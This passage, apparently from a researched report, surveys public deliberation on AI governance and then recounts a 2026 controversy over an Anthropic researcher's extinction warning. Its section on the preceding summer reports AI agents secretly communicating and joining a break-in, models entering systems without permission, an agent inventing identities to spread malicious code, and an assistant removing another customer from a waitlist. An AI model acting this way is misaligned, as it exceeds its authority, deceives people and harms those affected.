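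But the Cumbrian farmers were experts on sheep, and it took soil scientists to explain the caesium. Nobody has comparable experience of a superintelligence, and a bus driver can't be expected to judge whether a safety test would catch a model that hides its abilities. The usual reply is that the public should decide on aims and experts on means. Konya, Schirch and colleagues tested a process of this kind in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023). Members of the public discussed an issue online, software looked for points on which different groups agreed, and GPT-4 turned those points into a draft policy. Experts and the public then revised the draft before a final vote.

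That division works better for some questions than for others. Koçak and colleagues traced most of the disagreement about existential risk to causes and forecasts, on which a random group of citizens has no special insight. An assembly can't work out how likely a catastrophe is, but it can say how much precaution people want while experts disagree about the likelihood. Xiyue is drawn to assemblies but likewise thinks, in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (2026), that it is not enough to support them in general without asking which AI questions suit them.

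### Scrutiny

Companies and officials face fewer consequences for neglecting AI risks when nobody is watching. This argument for public scrutiny works only if they care about their reputations, outsiders can find out what they are doing, and enough people react. California's SB 53 relies partly on such scrutiny, since a developer that has to publish how it manages catastrophic risks has a reason to manage them well.

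The weakest assumption is that enough people will react. A company with billions at stake will take the time to follow a technical consultation, but most citizens won't, so organised groups may end up speaking for everyone. Radio New Zealand's *Citizens assemblies* (2026) reports this complaint about parliamentary committees, which invite anyone to comment and so tend to hear from the same people.

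Selection by lot is the standard remedy, because a lobby can't arrange for its members to be chosen. But Radio New Zealand also gives the case for letting people volunteer, which is that volunteers include experts on the subject and the people it affects most. A random sample of a hundred Britons might not include a single illustrator whose work a company has used to train AI. A lottery also doesn't limit the influence of the organisers, who set the question, write the briefing and invite the speakers, and a lobby may still try to influence the briefing.

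### Durability

President Biden's executive order on AI safety lasted less than 15 months before his successor cancelled it. One argument for involving the public is that rules last longer when the public helped to make them, because lobbying works best on issues few voters notice and politicians hesitate to undo popular rules. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, adds that Americans want action on AI but trust neither the federal government nor technology executives to take it, so rules that came only from them would start with little goodwill.

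Wider participation could also deepen political divisions over AI. Once a subject becomes popular, parties take sides on it, and a rule backed by only one party may not survive the next election. Discussion can also drive people apart, since the legal scholar Cass Sunstein has shown that groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme after they talk.

To prevent this, deliberative forums bring together people with different views and give them balanced material and a moderator. *From Clicks to Consensus* notes that such groups typically reach high rates of agreement. In Ireland, a citizens' assembly recommended in 2017 relaxing the country's near-total ban on abortion, a subject at least as divisive as AI, and voters agreed by two to one in a referendum the next year. But agreement among participants doesn't automatically spread to the wider public. In France, President Macron promised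 to pass on a citizens' convention's climate proposals "without filter", but he and parliament then dropped or weakened many of them. The Irish decision lasted because the whole electorate had voted on it.

### A public constitution for a chatbot

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with a method called Constitutional AI. The company writes a list of principles, the constitution, and the model learns to prefer answers that fit them. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to let the public write such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment.

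A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but could not match them by race. The researchers excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. Participants learned that their rules would help train a chatbot, and saw 21 example statements, seven of them from Anthropic's existing constitution. They voted on one another's statements and could add their own after 30 votes. The researchers reduced the 1,127 submitted statements to 275 by removing duplicates, nonsense and demands that this kind of training couldn't meet, such as that the AI report illegal activity.

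*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process amounts to majority rule. The researchers designed the scoring method to prevent this. Software found two groups of participants who voted alike. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. Suppose 90 per cent of the larger group and 30 per cent of the smaller one agree with a statement. Given the sizes of the groups, nearly 70 per cent of all participants agree with it, but its score is only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The cut-off was 0.723, which a statement reaches if about 85 per cent of each group agrees.

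This protects a minority only if it votes as a bloc that the software can detect. Deaf users scattered across both groups, for example, would not be protected. The method also discards the hardest questions. The examples Anthropic published include two statements that failed, one that AI should put the common good before individual rights and another that it should put individual liberty before collective welfare. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left the model to resolve conflicts between the surviving principles.

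About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on impartiality and on access for people with disabilities. The researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did equally well in tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions tested, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. But no test directly measured whether either model followed its constitution.

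When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it added a principle from this research about respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its whole list of principles with a 79-page document, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which thanks colleagues and external reviewers and counts "several Claude models" among its authors. In *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026), the law professor Abiri points out that the new constitution never refers to the public experiment, and concludes that the company showed that democratic input works and then ignored the evidence.

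That is too harsh about the earlier period, when the company did adopt one principle. Abiri also calls the half of the ideas that did not overlap "50% divergence", which sounds like disagreement, although a principle missing from one list need not conflict with anything on the other. But he is right in his main point, that Anthropic decided which of the public's ideas to use and could later write a new constitution without consulting the public again.

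### OpenAI's rankings

OpenAI has a comparable document, the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 English readers in 19 countries each to rank four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts and explain their choices. It then had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

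OpenAI adopted some of the resulting proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or practicality. It considered, for instance, whether looser rules might allow mass manipulation. The participants had judged individual answers without discussing such trade-offs, so the company had reason to consider them. But it did not ask the participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant. It acknowledges this, and that a largely automated process may not offer enough legitimacy.

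### Stanford's deliberative polls

Neither company's exercise involved much deliberation. In a deliberative poll, a method that Stanford's James Fishkin developed, a sample of the public answers a survey, reads a briefing, discusses it in small groups, questions experts and then answers the survey again.

Meta worked with Fishkin's laboratory on such a poll about chatbots in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people took part over a weekend in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, countries that Meta had selected. An advisory committee checked the briefing, which gave arguments for and against 38 proposals. Some concerned whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots, and whether people should be able to use them for romantic relationships. The table gives the percentage of participants who thought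 AI had a positive impact.

| | Spain | United States | Germany | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the weekend | 65.8 | 49.8 | 56.4 | 77.6 |
| After the weekend | 74.6 | 54.4 | 61.0 | 81.7 |
| Rise in percentage points | 8.8 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.1 |

Some participants also became more critical. In Spain and the United States, the share who agreed that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. The views of chatbot users and non-users generally converged, which is some evidence that discussion doesn't polarise people.

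The sample is less representative than it looks. The polling company YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people to find the 1,545, and weighting the results by age, gender and education can't correct for a greater interest in AI among people willing to spend a weekend deliberating. A control group of 1,108 people answered both surveys without deliberating. But 74 per cent of those assigned to the control group completed the second survey, while only 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate turned up, so the two groups may have differed in ways other than whether they deliberated.

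Stanford has since run two more deliberative polls on AI. The first, in October 2025, covered Colorado's AI Act, a state law on programs that help make decisions about jobs, healthcare and housing. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*, 202 people from across the country and 52 from Colorado took part, with control groups for both. The Colorado sample was small, so its results can give only a rough picture of opinion in the state, which has six million people.

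In the second poll, held in November 2025, 503 people in the United States and India discussed what AI agents should be allowed to do for their users. The forum involved Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, Cohere and DoorDash, and academics and non-profits checked the briefing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants liked agents for low-risk tasks but were wary of them in medicine and finance. They became more open to the riskier uses if an agent had to ask for approval before completing an action. They also wanted agents to ask users about their cultural norms rather than guess.

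The Collective Intelligence Project contributed findings to this forum from its Global Dialogues, regular surveys that ask people in many countries about AI. The sixth round had more than 1,000 participants, who were cautious about letting AI act independently on their behalf, according to the project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*. The group's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* argues that the work is urgent because companies are already deploying agents, and so are in effect settling these questions while others debate them.

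### Panels in London and Brussels

Governments were consulting experts and executives about AI. When Rishi Sunak held his summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, Connected by Data set up a People's Panel on AI because the public was absent. A specialist charity chose 11 people by lot to reflect the country's diversity. They spent several days attending public talks held around the summit, questioned speakers and wrote seven recommendations, including a greater role for citizens in governing AI. The panel was too small to represent the country, and the summit had no procedure for considering its recommendations.

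During Belgium's presidency of the Council of the European Union, its government brought together 60 residents, again chosen by lot, for three weekends between February and April 2024. They heard from experts and drew up messages about AI for European policymakers. The panel met too late to shape the EU's AI Act, because governments and the European Parliament had agreed on its content the previous December, but it could still influence how officials applied the law or later policy.

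### Forty people in Lausanne

*Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), from the AI Center at the Swiss technical university EPFL, gives figures for every stage of recruitment to the university's assembly. In 2025 the Federal Statistical Office drew 7,000 addresses at random from French-speaking Switzerland. Each person received a letter with a short questionnaire and an invitation to spend four days discussing AI. Of the 734 who answered, 177 were willing to come, about one in 40 of those invited.

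The volunteers were more educated than respondents as a whole (49 per cent had a university-level education, compared with 44 per cent), and fewer placed themselves on the political right. The organisers therefore set targets for age, sex, education and political outlook, and used a lottery weighted to bring the group as close to them as possible. When someone dropped out, they drew a replacement in the same way. In the final group of 40, 37.5 per cent had a university-level education. The lottery couldn't include people who never answered, though, and the organisers suspect that some stayed away because they felt they knew too little about AI.

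The assembly met over two weekends in November. On the first day Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI developed, how it works and what data, computing power and energy it requires. Two members of parliament from different parties then discussed regulation and Switzerland's digital independence. On the second day participants heard from more experts and drew up a long list of issues in small groups. On the third day they merged related issues and cut the list to five. On the fourth day they wrote proposals, debated them and voted, while an assistant edited the text on a large screen so that everyone could check the wording.

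The participants agreed on 20 proposals, including a federal office for AI, a tax or levy on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, a label for work made by humans, an independent body to audit AI and a task force against cybercrime. Loss of control was not one of the five issues, although 63 per cent of the survey's respondents had been very worried that AI might become too powerful or uncontrollable. Participants did raise the subject in the preamble, where they call AI a "good servant, bad master" and ask for limits on systems that make decisions by themselves.

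In the exit survey, which 39 of the 40 participants completed, EPFL scored 9.8 out of 11 for neutrality. However, the centre that organised and helped to pay for the assembly also supplied its main speaker, and one of the proposals asks for lasting public funding of AI research, naming EPFL as the first example. Participants may well have reached that view by themselves, but people new to a subject can more easily judge whether a speaker seems fair than notice what the speaker left out. An organiser with no stake in AI research, or a critic speaking alongside Salathé, would have made the result more convincing.

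The proposals bind nobody. The EPFL AI Center calls them a working basis for academic and political reflection and promises to publicise them.

### More worried or less?

The Swiss participants and Meta's both became more favourable towards AI on average, while the Harvard audience that heard Nate Soares argue that superintelligence would kill everyone became more worried. The obvious explanation is that people moved towards what they had heard. Salathé gave a general introduction, and Meta's participants discussed how chatbots should behave, which takes for granted that companies will build them. Meta's participants also gained practical experience, as the share who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose by between 7 and 12 percentage points in each country. None of these events tested what happens when a balanced group spends several days on the best arguments for and against a risk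 of extinction.

People can also come to view AI more favourably and still want rules for it. The Swiss participants left with a better opinion of the technology, but they also listed controls they wanted on it. Participants in the forum on agents similarly accepted more ambitious uses on condition that they kept the final say.

Some advocates would count reassurance as a success. Rose, who works for IBM but writes in a personal capacity, says that involving the public would bring AI into line with society's expectations, ease anxiety and boost adoption. The first aim is a reason to hold a forum, but the other two give a company a reason to prefer one kind of outcome. Because anxiety may be justified, a well-run forum has to be able to leave people more worried than before.

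### What the exercises have changed

Public input has led to a few changes at companies. Anthropic added its principle on disability, and OpenAI changed parts of the Model Spec. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says that it is investing in more public feedback of this kind. Any effect from the forum on AI agents is harder to detect. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists what people wanted but names no product that the company altered as a result. Cohere's chief AI officer said that the findings underlined the importance of what the company was already focusing on, which suggests that they did not change its priorities.

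The best example of a government acting after consulting the public comes from Taiwan. In March 2024 its digital ministry, then under Audrey Tang, sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including advertisements with AI-generated fakes of celebrities. The participants supported requiring platforms to verify who was paying for an advertisement and to share liability for fraud. A law that summer introduced such duties. The government already wanted to act against fraud, so it might have passed a similar law anyway, but the forum gave it evidence that people would accept strict rules for platforms.

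Other governments have been slower to commit. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI in its first interim report, according to Irish Legal News' *Call for citizens’ assembly on AI policy and ethics*. The committee had to repeat this in June 2026, when its vice chair urged the government to set one up (Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In Britain, the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly.

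*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving a citizens' panel real power. A hundred randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months, serve for two years and choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and the public. Companies could decline to adopt any of the three, but they would then be ineligible for federal contracts that required one. This answers the complaint that consultation changes nothing. It also makes it matter more who prepares the panel's training materials, a job Frazier would give to experts from government and industry.

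It is unclear how many people want such bodies. A British petition for a national citizens' assembly on AI, whose recommendations the government would have to enact, closed in September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*. Perhaps hardly anyone heard of it, since people sign the petitions that campaigns tell them about. But so far most of the pressure for citizens' assemblies on AI has come from academics, non-profits and a few politicians.

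## September 2026, when extinction risk became front-page news

The deliberative forums on AI had involved a few thousand people. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon brought the risk of human extinction from AI to the attention of many millions with seven posts on X. Coxon, a 27-year-old Briton unknown to the public, resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September and wrote that the leading AI companies were gambling with human lives. Within a week, senators, rival chief executives and President Trump had taken positions. Tom's Guide's *How AI 'Could kill us all'* describes a text from the writer's mother asking why a researcher would say such a thing.

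### The summer before

The break-in at Hugging Face became public in July, and the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published their investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, sent 70,000 messages in a week and begun taking over one another's tasks. Around 700 took part in the attack. *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026), published by PolitiFact on 2 September, listed other cases. Anthropic had disclosed that its models got into three organisations' systems without permission, and another agent had invented identities to trick people into installing malicious code. In a less serious case, a man told his AI assistant to book a gym class, and it removed another customer from the waiting list.

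The computer scientists Tuquero interviewed expected more attacks, some of them serious, but did not think the agents had come to life. Stuart Russell compared the agents to a chess program that is only pursuing its objective when it beats him, though he may not like it.

In late July, more than 1,100 people at AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

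Mathematicians had their own reasons to feel uneasy. Coxon won a silver medal for Britain at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016, and a Google DeepMind model reached the silver-medal standard in 2024. He noticed that models were improving at mathematics much faster than he had expected, according to a Wall Street Journal profile that also ran in the Hindustan Times as *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. Shortly before Coxon resigned, the mathematician Terence Tao warned in The Atlantic that AI was ending collaboration and the sharing of results in mathematics, and might soon do the same in the sciences.

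### Seven posts

Coxon published his first post at 8.04 p.m. Eastern time. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", and predicted systems that could break through almost any security and transform industries overnight.

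Coxon became famous for writing in his third post that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". He added that this was not a marketing stunt, because executives and senior researchers chose calmer words for the press than they used in private.

In the rest of the thread, Coxon tried to explain why such people carry on. He thought that many of OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's had but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would act responsibly. He called this a "hubristic gamble", according to The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, and wrote that a private company should not be making such a decision in its internal chat. He was hopeful about agreements between American companies, but thought preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on making models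 more capable. He ended by asking researchers at the companies whether they meant to stay quiet.

The first post had 115 million views by the next day, 142 million after about 36 hours and 169 million by Sunday. The count then barely rose, and was a little over 170 million on 24 September. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, including repeat appearances to the same user, so the count cannot support the figure of 100 million people in the summary line of Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). The third post, unlike the first, explicitly mentioned extinction. It had 24.1 million views in the copy that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced on 10 September, when the first had passed 150 million. News reports regularly attached the first post's view count to the third post's statement about extinction.

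### The replies

At 9.27 that evening Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, wrote, "Jacob is correct here". He said that he and his colleagues really did believe AI could kill all humans, and he himself put the chance of that happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He also said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan that was "clearly on track". Samuel Marks, another safety researcher there, also backed Coxon and said that people tend to become more worried as they become more senior. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a software blogger's chronology, records that the companies themselves were less forthcoming: Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news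 outlets.

By Wednesday afternoon, senators from both parties had joined in. Chris Murphy, a Democrat, accused the companies of racing blindly to build a "death machine". Ted Cruz, a Republican who usually argued for beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, which collected these reactions, described the AI companies as in "full panic" that both parties might turn on them before the midterm elections. In Britain, a former Treasury minister called for a treaty on superintelligence.

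Coxon told Bret Baier of Fox News that very intelligent systems were arriving and that there was strong evidence nobody knew how to control them. On another programme, he asked viewers to imagine a million drones activating at once.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a 3,800-word essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on Saturday 12 September. It begins with two of Coxon's worries, the Hugging Face attack and AI that improves itself. The next day CNN's Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill everyone. "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him," Amodei replied, though he thought the chance of things going wrong was not that high. Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman also publicly supported a slowdown.

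As paddo points out, Amodei agreed with Coxon about the danger but much less about the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a temporary ban. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting model training, and under his plan Anthropic would set its own speed while outside evaluators watched.

Other powerful people rejected the alarm. Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI companies depend on. He said he admired Coxon's courage but that predictions of armageddon were irresponsible. China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". When asked whether AI worried him, Trump said his only worry was losing to China. He also said the country needed no guardrail except a "strong and smart" president, and by 16 September he had called the fears a hoax.

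On Tuesday 15 September, a week after the resignation, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon headlined the Pro-Human Assembly, a forum in Washington. The two had already endorsed the same declaration on AI, but now their audience was following the news. Sanders complained that the public had had "virtually no input into the AI revolution", Common Dreams reported. Two weeks later, AI executives met Trump at the White House.

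### Why this warning spread

Insiders had said much the same before. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and his post drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma wrote that the world was in peril when he left Anthropic in February 2026. Judging by the view count, at most about a million people saw it.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the public had changed more than the message. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023, people were still marvelling at ChatGPT and data centres were not a political issue. Majorities turned against data centres in February and March 2026, around the time of Sharma's resignation. By September, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, were moving to restrict it. Because people already resented AI companies,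 they needed less persuading that the companies were reckless.

The blogger paddo gives more weight to the replies. The companies and their staff had mostly kept quiet after earlier resignations, but this time the head of alignment research confirmed the claim within an hour and a half and added a number. Coxon told WIRED that it was basically a question of timing and pointed to the agents that had recently escaped from their test environments.

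The July letter is a problem for each explanation. More than 1,100 insiders signed it a week after the Hugging Face disclosure, when opposition to data centres was already strong, but it had far less effect than Coxon's posts. Coxon gave the public a single person to focus on, a personal sacrifice and a sentence that anyone could repeat to a friend, which a letter about "tools" for pacing could not. He also posted after METR and Redwood had published the details of the attack. Most people in Engagious's August focus groups had never heard of the break-in, so his posts may have introduced a large audience to the summer's events as well as to his opinion of them.

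Chance probably helped Coxon's warning spread. Lichtenberg describes the "availability cascade", Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's term for a process in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. Something as trivial as which account shares a post first can start one. True warnings can spread this way as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence that he was right, or more right than Sharma.

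### Help, and the charge of a plot

Much of what Coxon's critics found suspicious is true. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive about his resignation at 7.46 that evening, 18 minutes before he announced it, so he had briefed the newspaper in advance. According to amuse on X's *Follow the Power*, a newsletter hostile to the AI safety movement, the first people to share his thread with their own comments, all within 15 minutes, were Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. All three work for organisations that campaign or publish on AI's dangers. Coxon told the Journal that he decided by himself to leave, then asked friends and people in the AI safety community for advice.

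He was also a real insider, though this is easy to overstate. He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 but at Anthropic for only four months, and his job was to make models more capable rather than safer. He revealed no secret documents or hidden incidents. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he answered, "No, not yet". He says he is not a whistleblower because he only repeated in public what researchers say in private.

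Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before he would have received his first Anthropic shares, so he gave up money by leaving. He says he no longer gains from a higher Anthropic valuation, but he still owns shares in OpenAI.

On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires reported that a public relations firm, DEY., had been arranging Coxon's interviews. The firm had also worked for Eliezer Yudkowsky. On Fox News, Baier had asked Coxon whether third parties had worked with him on his campaign, and Coxon had said, "Not at all." According to Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'*, the report relies on two unnamed people and an email in which DEY. tried to book Coxon for 9 September. Neither Coxon nor the firm had immediately commented. If the report is right, his answer was misleading at best, which damages his credibility about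 his own campaign. Hubinger's agreement, which anyone could read on X, doesn't depend on Coxon's credibility.

The Stanford Review's *INVESTIGATION* goes much further, alleging a coordinated, premeditated effort by effective altruists to win public support for a slowdown. It traces shared donors, former employers and forum accounts among the people involved in the July letter and what followed. The newsletter amuse on X adds that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, associated with Jaan Tallinn, recommended $516,000 for Encode AI and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project in 2025. Tallinn also led Anthropic's first big investment round in 2021.

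Those links are worth reporting, and they show that Coxon's first supporters belonged to a network with money and experience. But people who share a fear can fund one another's work and pass on one another's posts without conspiring. The newsletter concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing anyone. His funding would also be an odd way to enrich Anthropic's investors, since the organisations he funds demand restrictions on what Anthropic may build.

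In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), veteran AI researcher Ben Goertzel portrays Coxon as a long-standing believer in AI doom who entered the industry and waited for his moment, though he accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere. Coxon had read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and mixed with rationalists in London. But a former colleague remembers him as a "normal researcher" with no special passion for safety, and a friend who thought pretraining work might be dangerous once tried and failed to talk him out of doing it. Coxon might have behaved this way if he had a long-standing plan, but also if he later changed his mind.

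### What reporters could check

Coxon's most quoted sentence is about what people at AI companies believe, which reporters could check by asking them. Replies from Hubinger, Marks and Pachocki supported the claim, though nobody surveyed the staff. Coxon also said that many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, which suggests that "the people building AI" was too broad. Whether AI could kill everyone by 2030 is a separate question that reporters could not settle quickly.

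Much of the coverage confused warnings about dangerous AI with predictions of extinction. The physicist Edwar Davila Montenegro complains in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* (2026) that a conditional warning can become a fixed date as people repeat it. Someone who predicts dangerous systems by 2030 still has to argue that companies will release them, and that the systems will defeat every safeguard and then kill everyone. Evidence about cyberattacks doesn't establish that they would kill everyone.

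The Los Angeles Times' *Will ‘Coxon Day’ save us from AI destruction?* (2026) states as fact a forecast that may turn out to be correct, that AI is on track to become smarter than humans within a few years. The columnist also quotes ChatGPT on why nobody fully understands how systems like ChatGPT reach their conclusions. The column's title comes from Yudkowsky's suggestion that future generations might celebrate 8 September.

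Some coverage got even basic facts wrong. Lichtenberg and paddo both describe Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", as an Anthropic researcher. The Journal reports that Benton had left Anthropic for METR in late August and had been on the same Olympiad team as Coxon. He is still a knowledgeable witness, but readers took him for a current employee with no connection to Coxon.

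In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* (2026), the Irish Times columnist Hugh Linehan judged that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers". A Fox News column, which Formosa Deportiva's *Las advertencias de extinción de la IA dominan los titulares* carried in Spanish, acknowledged that answers were scarce because journalists who cover everything from politics to war have little idea how serious the threat is, and the specialists they would normally ask disagree.

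Other critics thought reporters had asked the wrong people. The linguist Emily Bender objected that programmes treated anyone from the industry as an expert, whether enthusiast or doomsayer, and either ignored critics or put them in a "sceptics box". Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, which quotes her, argues that journalists assumed a technology's makers must know best about its future. Building a model teaches a researcher how it behaves in tests, but gives no special insight into epidemics, power grids or armies, which would matter just as much in a catastrophe. Gary Marcus made a similar complaint about the insiders' knowledge.

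The angriest criticism came from Karl Bode, a technology journalist. His *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026) accuses the press of chasing clicks with a "work of fiction" that spared it from challenging wealth and power. He is right that interviewers seldom pressed Coxon for evidence. He also points out that Coxon used a Fox News appearance to praise Trump as a dealmaker and to agree with him that warnings about global warming were overblown, which casts doubt on Coxon's judgement of scientific evidence. But Bode describes the central claim as saying that software has become sentient and escaped control. Coxon's thread did not claim this, and some of the coverage warned readers against that misunderstanding. Tom's Guide, for example, told them that an AI could be dangerous without waking up or hating anyone.

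Marcus, who had dismissed Blake Lemoine's claims in 2022, was more measured than Bode. He thought Coxon exaggerated what AI was likely to do soon, but called the thread a "disconcerting (and plausible)" first-hand account of how two leading companies think.

### "More than 10 per cent"

On 9 September, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on the BBC's *Newsnight* about Hubinger's figure. He said it was "not unreasonable", and she replied, "Wow. Oh my god."

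Derbyshire could have asked Hinton where such a figure comes from. Hubinger's estimate expresses the strength of his belief. He did not calculate it from past cases, as an insurer would for house fires, because there are no past extinctions by AI to count. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* calls such figures guesswork that looks mathematical when expressed as a percentage. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* likens them to Silicon Valley start-up pitches, in which investors expect grand numbers and know that most will prove empty.

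The number is still useful. "Could" covers everything from one chance in a million to near certainty, and Hubinger told people roughly how large he thought the risk was. Readers also learn something important about Anthropic when they hear that its head of alignment research thinks this way. The mistake is to report his estimate as though someone had measured the danger. *Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026) criticises journalists for parroting round numbers, but it also drops Hubinger's "personally" and "greater than" and reports him as saying there is a 10 per cent chance.

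A simple remedy for reporters was to print more than one estimate. Amodei, Hubinger's employer, told CNN the chance of disaster was not that high. The AI specialists who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median estimate of 5 per cent. Davila Montenegro suggests that forecasters should also state their assumptions and say what observation would change their minds, and an interviewer can ask for both without a degree in computer science.

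### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

Many people on the left were quick to answer Coxon that AI companies talk about extinction to sell AI. By their argument, warnings that AI could kill everyone make it look immensely powerful, and companies profit when their products look powerful, so the public should discount the warnings.

Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) that extinction warnings help sell AI, because a technology that can wipe out civilisation can surely handle some work emails. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies the same argument to investors, to whom a machine that could end the world also sounds worth an enormous share of society's money. An earlier example is GPT-2, a model that OpenAI held back in 2019 as too dangerous. When OpenAI did release it,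 the warning turned out to have mainly made people curious about the company, according to The Straits Times' *AI’s doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing*.

Anthropic has used dread in an advertisement. In July 2026, during a World Cup match, it showed a burning house, cameras scanning faces in a crowd and then, just after a voice asked who would apply the brakes, a cemetery. Altman said he at first took it for a parody, according to Playtech's *Creatorul Claude sugerează într-o reclamă că AI-ul ar putea ucide omenirea*. But the advertisement promoted Anthropic as the company that worries, rather than AI as a weapon, and it was unusual. Serazio studied more than 70 AI commercials and found themes of entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. If the threat of extinction helped sell software, more advertisements would probably use it.

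It is also doubtful that the companies profited in September. AI shares fell during the alarm, and politicians called for hearings and pauses just as OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public. Big Technology concludes that if the warnings were marketing, they were a massive failure. That failure doesn't rule out a marketing motive, and the companies might hope to gain in another way. Trump's adviser David Sacks told them to stop pretending that their motive for slowing down was purely altruistic, and some critics think the leaders want rules that would preserve their advantage over smaller rivals. That suspicion applies more strongly to Amodei, whose plan would let Anthropic keep training models, than to Coxon, whose temporary ban would have stopped Anthropic from improving them.

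Coxon's lost shares are evidence that he means what he says, as is the fact that Goertzel, who resents the whole campaign, doesn't doubt his sincerity. His sacrifice was limited, because he kept his OpenAI shares and, as Big Technology observes, critics of AI companies can look forward to podcasts, book deals and jobs. He told WIRED that he might become an independent commentator or work for an auditor. Still, he would have made more money from AI by waiting two months.

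Serazio accepts that the risks may be real and says the warnings are part of the sale "intentional or not", so proof that Coxon is sincere would not refute him. But this version of his argument gives no reason to disbelieve the warnings, because a claim that helps a company can still be true. Sincerity doesn't show that a claim is well supported either, as Lemoine's sincere but badly supported belief in LaMDA illustrates.

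Some warnings also came from people who weren't selling AI, such as Norbert Wiener, Hinton after he left Google, and the UN's scientific panel. Yudkowsky has a book to promote and depends on donors who share his fears, but he gains nothing from sales of AI products such as Claude.

Anyone who distrusts a warning because the speaker has money at stake should be just as wary of reassurance. Huang can sell more chips if nobody pauses, and Trump had promised voters that America would win the race. Few of those who dismissed Coxon's warning as marketing questioned Huang's motives in the same way.

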